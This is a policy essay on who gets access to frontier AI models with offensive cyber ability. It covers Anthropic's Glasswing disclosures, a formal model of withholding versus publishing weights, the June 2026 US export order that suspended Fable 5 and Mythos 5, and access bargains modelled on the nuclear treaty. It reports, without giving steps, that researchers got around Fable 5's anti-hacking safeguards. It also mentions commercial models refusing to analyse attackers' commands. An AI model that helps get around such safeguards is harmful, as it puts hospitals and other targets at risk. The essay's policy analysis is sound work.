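| The project fixed it | 75 |

Only one in seven of the serious flaws Anthropic reported had a fix. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes a dashboard showing that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all levels of severity in 281 projects and knew of 97 fixes. These numbers understate the fixes that resulted, because the programme was only six weeks old and some projects fix flaws without announcing it. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Their projects lacked people to write and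 check fixes more than they lacked access to the model.

### How far ahead the model was

Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, which is a working method of attacking it.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

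The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in the code of curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked.

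These findings make Anthropic's decision easier to defend. Exploit writing, the skill that had clearly improved, is the one attackers need most, and defenders without Mythos could still search for flaws with public models. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning product for businesses, customers used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. But defenders also benefit from exploit writing, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves a small team from spending days on false alarms.

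### Everyone runs the software

The same operating systems, browsers and open-source components run in Lilongwe and London, so a flaw in one of them exposes both cities. Only a few organisations could use Mythos to look for such flaws. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, but as of June it had admitted about 200 to Project Glasswing.

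In Anthropic's defence, a repair protects everyone who installs it. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a clinic in Lilongwe can install the fix as well as a bank in London. Giving the AI model to the clinic instead might not have protected even the clinic, which may have nobody who can use it, and would have protected no one else. Choosing partners by the number of people they protect resembles the vaccine allocation model of Emanuel and colleagues, under which each dose would go where it prevented the most harm.

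But this defence does not cover software written for a single organisation, such as a national tax office or hospital group may use, because no Glasswing partner will repair it. Fixes also help only those who install them. Once a company publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, so anyone who updates late may be in more danger than before.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) is about "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install fixes. Many of them have been safe mainly because they were not worth attacking. Murphy and Stone argue that AI will change this by making attacks cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government test in which an AI's full attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about £65. At that price, a criminal can afford to try attacking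 thousands of small hospitals.

Speed is a further problem for them. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund paper (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), cites data showing that intruders now take 29 minutes on average to spread from the first machine they enter. A hospital whose only computer technician is asleep will not respond in time. Adrian and colleagues warn of a "global security divide" that leaves developing economies exposed, and say Glasswing highlights the risk that advanced defences will remain concentrated in a few places and institutions.

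Early access to Mythos would not have solved most of this. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most successful break-ins still result from basic failings such as default passwords and missing updates. A hospital can fix these without a frontier model, if it has someone to do the work.

### Measuring delay group by group

People who favour withholding a model usually say that it buys time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks who has to wait during that time, and builds a mathematical model to compare four policies:

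- **Controlled access:** the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model through its service.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model now, and the developer publishes the weights later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes the weights at once, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes the weights at once with hardly any safeguards.

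Three groups might use the model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as spy agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for an alternative if they cannot get the model. Opportunistic adversaries attack only when the tools are easy to obtain. Defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteers who protect software and networks.

A group that cannot use the withheld model may find a substitute that is good enough for the task by building, stealing or distilling one, buying access through an intermediary, or downloading a rival's open model. The group's acquisition rate, λ, measures how quickly this happens and is the sum of the rates for the separate routes. Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The average wait is 1/λ, or about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 for defenders.

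The rate λ also gives the chance of having found a substitute by a particular date. In a very short time Δt, someone who has none finds one with probability λΔt. The chance of still having none after time t is therefore (1 − λΔt)^(t/Δt), which approaches e^(−λt) as Δt shrinks. The chance of having found one by then is 1 − e^(−λt).

If the developer publishes the model, the chance of having the capability rises to 1. Let q be the model's usefulness to the group. Publication then adds

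q × [1 − (1 − e^(−λt))] = q·e^(−λt)

to the capability that the group can expect to have at time t. Put simply, publication helps a group only to the extent that the group would otherwise still be waiting.

After one year, 61 percent of sophisticated adversaries and 50 percent of defenders have a substitute. If the model is equally useful to both (q = 1), publishing it adds 0.39 to the adversaries' expected capability and 0.50 to the defenders'. Defenders gain more because a larger share of them still lacks a substitute.

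The model may be less useful to defenders than to adversaries, since an adversary needs only one flaw and a defender has to deal with all of them. After one year, defenders gain more as long as the model is at least e^(−(0.95 − 0.70)), or 78 percent, as useful to them as to adversaries. In Commey's baseline it is 86 percent as useful (0.95 against 1.10), so defenders gain slightly more. The last two columns of the table use those values.

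| Time since the decision | Adversaries with a substitute | Defenders with a substitute | Publication adds to adversaries | Publication adds to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | 16% | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 6 months | 38% | 30% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 1 year | 61% | 50% | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 2 years | 85% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.23 |

With these numbers, publication helps adversaries more than defenders for the first seven months, and defenders more after that. An official who worries about the next three months and one who worries about the next two years could therefore disagree about publication even if they accept the same assumptions.

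Commey makes clear that the rates are guesses, and nobody has measured how long either group takes to find substitutes. The ordering could also be wrong. If defenders found substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, publication would benefit adversaries 3.7 times as much as defenders, assuming equal usefulness to both. Some defenders find substitutes quickly. While the EU was still waiting for Mythos, OpenAI offered the Commission one of its own models, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

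### What can reverse the ranking

Publication may do more harm than good even if it adds more to defenders than to sophisticated adversaries, because opportunistic attackers gain nearly the full value of the model. They have almost no substitute while the developer withholds it, so their λ is close to zero and e^(−λt) is close to 1.

If the model is equally useful to all three groups, then after a year defenders gain 0.50 from publication, sophisticated adversaries gain 0.39 and opportunists gain about 1.00. The two groups of attackers together gain about 1.39, or 2.8 times as much as defenders. If the groups are otherwise comparable, publication reduces harm overall only if a unit of capability prevents more than 2.8 times as much harm when a defender has it as it causes when an attacker does. That is possible, because one volunteer's repair can protect millions of users, but it would need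 evidence.

Commey also assigns a one-time, irreversible loss to both open policies, because a developer cannot recall published weights. Controlled access can cause lasting losses too, for example if thieves break into the provider or a government takes control of it. The baseline sets the losses from controlled access at zero, which favours control, though other calculations in the paper vary them.

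If a hostile state already has an equally good model, withholding this one does not weaken that state. Withholding it still keeps the model from opportunists, but it also leaves the excluded defenders to face that state without the same tools.

### Which policy does best

Commey turns these effects into a single measure of welfare and calculates it for 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Each policy is best somewhere.

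| Policy | Conditions that favour it | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Severe opportunistic misuse, slow adversaries | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | Fairly high misuse, but large benefits from wide defence | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | Moderate misuse, fast adversaries | 43.6% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Very little misuse | 6.8% |

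The shares in the last column depend on how widely the assumptions vary, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access is best in 7.7 percent of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3 percent with wider ones, where safeguarded open weights are best in 33.4 percent. The calculation therefore cannot settle whether a developer should publish a model, but it shows which facts would matter. The size of the benefits from wide access affects the ranking at least as much as the speed of adversaries does, and arguments about withholding often leave those benefits out.

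In the baseline case, giving defenders access first for 1.72 years scores best, narrowly ahead of publishing immediately with safeguards. Glasswing resembles this approach, except that Anthropic has not promised to publish the weights. Anthropic expected rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months of June 2026 and warned that they might release those models without adequate safeguards, so a competitor could end the defenders' head start.

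A window is useful only if defenders finish their repairs before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. If defenders complete repairs at rate μ and the window lasts for time τ, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. The first part is the chance that the repair comes before the substitute, and the second is the chance that one of them happens before the window closes. Commey assumes that μ is 2.5 a year, which means that an average repair takes about five months. The chance of success is then 60 percent for a six-month window and 70 percent for a twelve-month one. Making the window longer than that hardly helps, because even an endless one would succeed only 72 percent of the time. Faster repairs would do more, which is a reason to pay the overloaded maintainers of open-source projects.

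Developers have a conflict of interest in these questions, because they can profit from restricting a model even if this makes nobody safer. As Commey notes, they can also profit from publishing a model while its misuse harms other people. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing. This would help if that body also chose the recipients and included some in countries that had none.

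### Defenders in poorer countries

Commey treats defenders as one group, but the EU's cyber agency and a hospital in Malawi don't look for substitutes at the same speed. Adding a separate group of poorer defenders to the model shows what difference this could make, though the numbers here are only illustrative.

If these defenders find substitutes at a rate of 0.20 a year, they wait five years on average. Only 18 percent have one after the first year, so publication adds 0.82 at full usefulness, more than twice the 0.39 it adds for sophisticated adversaries. On this measure, withholding causes the longest delays for people with the fewest alternatives.

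The model may be much less useful to poor countries, though. If they lack chips and trained staff, the published model could be worth only 0.3 to them, and publication would add 0.25, which is less than adversaries gain. To gain more than adversaries, they would have to get at least 47 percent as much use from the model as adversaries do. Publication also gives the model to opportunists, who will probably pick the easiest targets. So a poor country could gain more access from publication than anyone else and still end up less safe.

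A head start for others does not help them much if they are slow to install the resulting repairs. Suppose they take two years on average to install a repair (μ = 0.5). Their chance of finishing in time is then 18 percent with a six-month window and 26 percent with a twelve-month one.

Such defenders most need ready-made protection, and Anthropic has begun to offer more of it. Since August 2026 its business customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive suggested fixes, though they cannot give the model other instructions, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Security companies can build similar tools for their customers. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which benefits users in every country. In October it opened its most capable models, at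 three levels of access, to security teams that apply and qualify.

These arrangements give a hospital much of the benefit while keeping the most dangerous uses out of reach. But a hospital with no security budget cannot buy the scanning product, and may have nobody to check its suggested fixes. A regional response team could do this work for several countries. It could serve well over 100 million people, so even a strict version of Anthropic's criterion would not exclude it.

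The team would still depend on a service that others can cut off. The American order of June 2026 against Mythos 5 also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A service can also refuse a defender's requests. After the break-in of July 2026, Hugging Face turned to an open model because commercial models had refused to analyse the attackers' commands. Commey suggests that response teams keep a vetted model on their own computers for such emergencies, though its developer might not have to publish it.

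## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, an order in a letter from the American commerce secretary cut off cyber defenders in partner countries. It also left the public everywhere without access to Fable 5 from the evening of 12 June until 1 July.

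### From launch to restoration

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the finding to the Treasury secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, says that the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

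The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's staff. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone but left its other models running.

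That weekend more than 80 cyber security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored access for a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 again at one of these organisations, but not at a French power company.

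The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still consulting the government about which foreign partners should regain access to Mythos 5, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026).

### What each side said about the danger

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. Sacks said that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon. He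 named CAISI, the department's testing centre, as the office that assesses models.

Anthropic responded on the night of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the letter contained no specific details of the concern. As the company understood it, someone had asked Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and the model had found a few minor ones that were already known. After two weeks of tests, Anthropic added that weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tried could do this too, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

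Anthropic was judging its own product, with a lot of money at stake, but its account has some support from the other side. *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary by the law professor Christakis, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. If a Chinese model could do what Fable 5 did, Chinese military intelligence gained nothing from this particular bypass.

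But officials did not have Anthropic's test results on 12 June. They knew that someone had got past a safeguard on a model that was otherwise the same as Mythos 5, and they could not know how much more the method could do. That is a good reason to stop the service for a few days while someone checks, but a weaker reason to stop it for 18 days. Anthropic eventually trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

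Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier that year the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking skills. None of this proves retaliation, and two weeks later the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, which suggests that it was worried about powerful models from other companies too.

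### Whether answering a prompt is an export

In an "is informed" letter, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, starting at once. Ordinary export rules are public and apply to every seller. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Kessler told the committee that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. BIS can therefore act quickly, which is useful when a shipment is about to leave port.

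Lutnick relied on two legal powers, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown says these powers had never before been used for a requirement that covers every foreigner in the world.

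The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, through the idea of a "deemed export". If an American company shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to Canada, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. The rule applies only if the company "releases" technology or source code to that person. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might have been trying to control:

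| Object of control | Does a customer abroad receive it? | Difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | No, they stay on the provider's computers | A control would affect some of Anthropic's foreign staff but not its ordinary users |
| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Yes, if the safeguards fail | The letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers |
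| Use of the running model | Yes | Export controls have not traditionally covered the remote use of software |

BIS itself had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which probably would not have been needed if BIS already had that power.

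The government's best reply is probably that distillation can gradually reveal some of what the weights contain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers this with a comparison to software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code for a computer to run. A skilled engineer can work back from object code to source code, but the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the mere possibility of distillation would not make access a release.

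That is a strong argument about the existing rules, but it is less convincing about what the rules should be, since Anthropic itself has reported large-scale distillation. Congress could reasonably decide that remote use of some models needs a licence, but it had not done so in June.

On 23 June, a customer asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The customer, Legion LegalTech, is a company in San Jose, California, that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. One of its arguments relies on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic and political importance. According to Rasser, the doctrine was central to a Supreme Court decision in February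 against the administration's emergency tariffs.

No court appears to have ruled on the case by early December 2026. Legion got most of what it wanted when the government withdrew the controls a week after the lawsuit began, and American courts usually decline to rule on orders that are no longer in force. The next company to receive such a letter may therefore face the same unanswered legal question.

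### The reaction abroad and the G7 talks

French politicians across the political spectrum responded in similar ways. Christakis reports that Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French AI company Mistral, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A European Commission spokesperson said that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

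Britain's AI Security Institute, which looks for the kind of weakness that had worried Washington, also lost access while it was evaluating the models, The Next Web reports. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for partners to take part in setting the standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The EU and several European governments were angry but still wanted to be part of the American supply chain. The same article notes that they had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and other goods for AI.

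The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Delegates and Lutnick discussed exempting a few "trusted partners" from the ban. Diplomats said the partners could be countries or companies (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*). The French government argued that it was also dangerous to deny the models to allies, who needed them to protect energy, water and health networks (Al Majalla, *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*). President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea, which is not a G7 member, attended a session on AI with President Trump and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

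techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that the leaders used their joint statement to ask officials to study the effects of frontier AI on financial stability, productivity and jobs, while the access scheme remained under discussion. Macron expected progress within weeks, according to the G7 Research Group. Before the month ended, the Commerce Department withdrew the controls that the partners wanted to be exempt from. No G7 scheme appears to have been published by early December 2026. Access to the most restricted models has instead been arranged case by case. For example, the EU's cyber security agency had obtained Mythos 5 by September.

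It matters whether a trusted partner is a country or an organisation. A list of countries would probably begin with the G7 and might never include Malawi. A hospital group in Malawi could at least apply under a scheme for organisations, if it met the security requirements and the scheme accepted applicants from any country.

### Interruption, secrecy and nationality

The interruption itself did limited harm. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few people could have come to depend on it, and a health ministry using Claude could have gone back to the previous model, Opus 4.8. Legion told the court that the harm it suffered was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", which is hard to believe when its competitors had lost the same model. The loss was more serious for organisations using Mythos 5 to repair important software. A government would do much more harm by withdrawing a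 model that clinics had used every day for two years.

The secrecy is harder to excuse than the short notice. A health inspector who finds poison in a restaurant kitchen can close it that evening without notice, but the inspector works under a published law and has to record the reason, and the owner can appeal. If the danger from Fable 5 was real, 90 minutes' notice was defensible, because a longer warning would also have given attackers time to use the bypass. That danger could also justify keeping the technique secret, but not the standard the government used to decide that the bypass warranted a worldwide order.

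Sorting people by nationality was a poor way to reduce the danger. Christakis points out that the order applied to a French or British engineer defending a hospital but not to a cybercriminal with an American passport. Christakis nevertheless rejects the claim that the United States had used a "kill switch" against Europe. The administration reportedly began by asking Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. When that failed, it had no quick legal way to order this, because export law concerns foreigners and the main emergency-powers law requires a threat that comes largely from abroad. The government had faced a similar limit with strong encryption in the 1990s, when it restricted exports but not use at home.

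On this reading, the order was a safety measure that used the wrong legal tool, and a European government given the same warning would also have been under pressure to act. This is persuasive for 12 June, when the order had the same effect in Ohio as in Paris. It explains less about 26 June, when American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. The reason may have been innocent, since American officials knew those organisations best, but defenders in allied countries still had to wait.

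In June, American customers lost the models along with foreign ones, which gave them a reason to complain to their own government, and one of them sued it. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If providers learn to sort users this way, a future order could cut off only foreigners, who have no vote in the United States.

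### A power that people abroad cannot control

The most far-reaching objection is to the power to cut access, even if no one uses it. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit developed the modern version of the republican idea of domination in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to take the other's interests and opinions into account. He later extended the idea to relations between states.

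By this standard, a ministry that relied on an American model was in the same position on 8 June as on 13 June, and the order only made that position obvious. Washington can influence other governments without using this power, because a government that fears losing access may hesitate to oppose it on other issues. Woodward and Rogoyski expect producer states to ask for concessions in return for continued access, such as limits on cooperation with China, and say the United Arab Emirates has already accepted such terms.

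One objection is that refusing to supply something is not interference. A baker who is free to close the shop does not dominate the neighbourhood, because people can buy bread elsewhere. Domination does depend on the alternatives, and in June most users had several, including GPT-5.5 and Chinese open-weight models, so someone summarising patient records was hardly dominated. But a defender who needed Mythos 5 had no equally good substitute, and the companies most likely to produce one were subject to the same American government.

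A more serious reply is that a state may stop a dangerous service. If a model can help people attack hospitals, somebody ought to be able to switch it off, and the government with authority over the provider is the obvious candidate. Pettit's theory allows for this, because a law that interferes with people does not dominate them if they share control over it through elections, courts and a right to object. Americans have these forms of control over the Commerce Department, at least in principle, but a health minister in Lilongwe has none.

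Malawi should not have a veto over American security decisions, because if 190 governments each had one, nobody could stop a dangerous model. This puts full republican control out of reach, but the United States could bind itself in advance to rules that an independent body can enforce. A foreign ministry would then still depend on American decisions, but not on the whim of a single official. Publishing the reasons for a decision serves the same purpose, because nobody can contest the decision without knowing them.

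The US government has commercial reasons for restraint. American developers earn a growing part of their revenue abroad, and a long ban could have damaged confidence in all of them. These reasons probably helped to end the June shutdown quickly. But they protect foreign users only while the revenue seems more important than the danger, and the countries that spend the most get the most protection.

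### American review before release

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order setting out a voluntary procedure. Developers may show the government an advanced model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The executive order expressly creates no licensing requirement. A classified threshold determines which models it covers, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by the British think tank RUSI.

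The letter to Anthropic made this procedure less voluntary than it looks. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew his bureau could restrict a model if they bypassed the procedure. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, first to a short list of government-approved partners. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

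For users abroad, a review before release is better than a sudden withdrawal, because nobody has yet built anything on the model. But it also makes the government's power harder to see. When the department switched off Fable 5, the news was widely reported. If officials quietly persuade a company to leave a country off the list for its next model, people there may never learn that they could have had access.

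### Possible remedies

Each of the main remedies would have solved a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it would have done in June 2026 | What it would have left unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria and written findings | Shown whether a narrow bypass justified a worldwide order | The interruption, if the danger was real |
| Notice before withdrawal | Given customers time to switch to another model | The risk that attackers would use the same time |
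| A treaty guaranteeing access | Given allied governments a right to consultation | The position of countries outside the treaty |
| Local hosting of the weights | Kept the model running in other countries | The danger from copies that nobody abroad could switch off |

Rasser proposes the most detailed procedure. Congress would create an independent agency to review frontier models before release, with a 72-hour emergency review for urgent threats. The agency could then impose a temporary restriction, which would lapse unless it published written findings within 30 days. Its response would depend on severity, so a narrow bypass would require a repair and monitoring, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order.

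On that timetable, a restriction could last longer than the 18 days of June. The proposal would improve the process because someone other than the accuser would check the claim, and milder measures would be available. If Anthropic's account of the bypass is right, Fable 5 would have stayed online under the proposal while its developers repaired the safeguard. The proposal also needs funding, as CAISI, which Rasser would build on, has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024.

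Reviewers would also need a standard for judging how severe a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can discover it. These criteria are sensible, and the June bypass would score very low on the first if weaker models could do the same. But the companies would be writing the test for their own products, so a public body should decide the final version.

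Advance notice works better for planned changes than for emergencies. A company that retires an old model can give a year's warning at little risk, but a government that announces a dangerous flaw a month before acting on it helps attackers. In an emergency, a rule requiring the provider to keep its next-best safe model running serves customers better. Anthropic did this in June by keeping Opus 4.8 running, since the order did not cover it.

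Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access like those they already seek for energy and weapons. The producer state would publish its criteria for restrictions, consult its partners in advance, exempt allied defenders and offer a remedy if it broke the agreement. Small countries could negotiate as a group, since Malawi has little to offer on its own. But the United States could still cut off access, and its allies have doubted such American assurances before.

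In the earlier case, satellite navigation, the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate for years. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington, Russia revived GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. The combined cost was tens of billions of dollars. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the possibility of denial alone made allies and rivals pay for alternatives. They expect assurances about AI to be even less credible, because private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

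Copying Galileo would be harder with AI. A navigation satellite provides much the same service for years, whereas a model can fall behind in months, and the cost of a new one keeps rising. Europe might build a good fallback without ever matching the best American model. But the precedent is more encouraging for countries that build nothing. Other governments built alternatives to GPS because they distrusted the United States, and phones in Malawi can now use all four satellite systems for free, so Malawi became less dependent on the United States too. A European model would do the same for Malawi only if its makers published the weights or sold access cheaply.

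Local hosting protects best against a sudden order, but it also moves responsibility for safety to the host country. If researchers found a serious bypass of the safeguards on a model running in Malawi's national data centre, the Malawian government would have to decide whether to stop running the model, and it has no equivalent of CAISI to test the claim. A fair licence could let the operator keep the model whatever the US government decided, while requiring it to install safety fixes promptly. The developer's government would still have to permit the transfer of the weights.

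Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to use at least two suppliers, preferably under different producer governments, in addition to storing an open-weight model. Governments should also practise switching to the stored model, since an untested fallback may fail when the clinics need it. The United States similarly told its national security agencies, in a June 2026 memorandum, to draw on models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of the systems they depend on.

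## Proposals to trade access to AI for restraint

A government that wants a reliable supply of AI could offer something in exchange, such as a promise to let inspectors into its data centres or a promise not to build dangerous models. Governments made a similar bargain over nuclear energy in 1968, and many proposals for AI copy it.

### What the nuclear bargain delivered

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows the five members that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons. They must not help anyone else get one and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material. In return, these members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries able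 to supply it promise to help them.

The restraint mostly held. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty isn't the only reason, since the weapons are expensive and many countries had a powerful ally to protect them. The IAEA helps about 150 countries with peaceful uses of nuclear technology, such as cancer treatment and pest control, but only about 30 countries run nuclear power stations. Many others could not have afforded one, and the treaty provided no money to build one.

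A country can also use nuclear technology supplied for peaceful purposes to build a weapon. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel and used it in a nuclear device, which it set off in May 1974 and called a peaceful explosion. India had never joined the NPT, so it did not break the treaty. The main suppliers of nuclear technology then agreed on stricter export rules, but in 2008 they exempted India from the most important one. India can therefore import civilian nuclear technology without having given up its weapons.

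Many states also call the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty unfair because they gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, while the five nuclear powers promised only to negotiate disarmament. More than fifty years later, those five still have most of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. In 2017, 122 states voted for a new treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

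A defender of the NPT can reply that the treaty was worth joining even for a country that received no technology, because countries without weapons benefit from one another's promises. Brazil, for example, is safer because Argentina has no bomb. This argument is weaker for AI. Kenya gains little from a promise by Tanzania not to train a frontier model, because Tanzania could not afford to train one anyway. An AI bargain would have to attract most countries through the access it offers, and access to technology is the part of the nuclear bargain that delivered less.

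### When poorer countries hold the resource

The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 reverses the positions of richer and poorer countries, because it covers genetic resources, many of which are in poorer countries. One example is a plant whose chemistry might lead to a new drug. A company that wants to study the plant needs the consent of its country of origin, if that country requires it, and must agree to share the benefits, which can be money, research or technology.

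Countries that supply genetic resources usually don't get the benefits of the research in return, according to Tech Policy Press. One reason is that researchers can often work from a genetic sequence in a public database, which leaves the country with nothing to withhold.

Withholding something other countries need has sometimes worked as a bargaining tactic. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization because companies abroad were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years later, WHO's members agreed that manufacturers receiving samples would have to offer something in return, such as a portion of their vaccines in a pandemic. But withholding the samples had put other countries at risk, because scientists needed them to track the virus.

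Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the public text and images used to train AI models may be comparable to genetic resources. If so, poorer countries have already lost much of their bargaining power, because developers have copied what is online. A country such as Malawi could still bargain with data that developers lack, such as recordings of spoken Chichewa or anonymised medical scans. Belfield also mentions that poorer countries might have bargaining power because misuse of AI there could harm richer countries. That may be true, but it would give more bargaining power to countries that looked more dangerous.

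### Three motives and five difficulties

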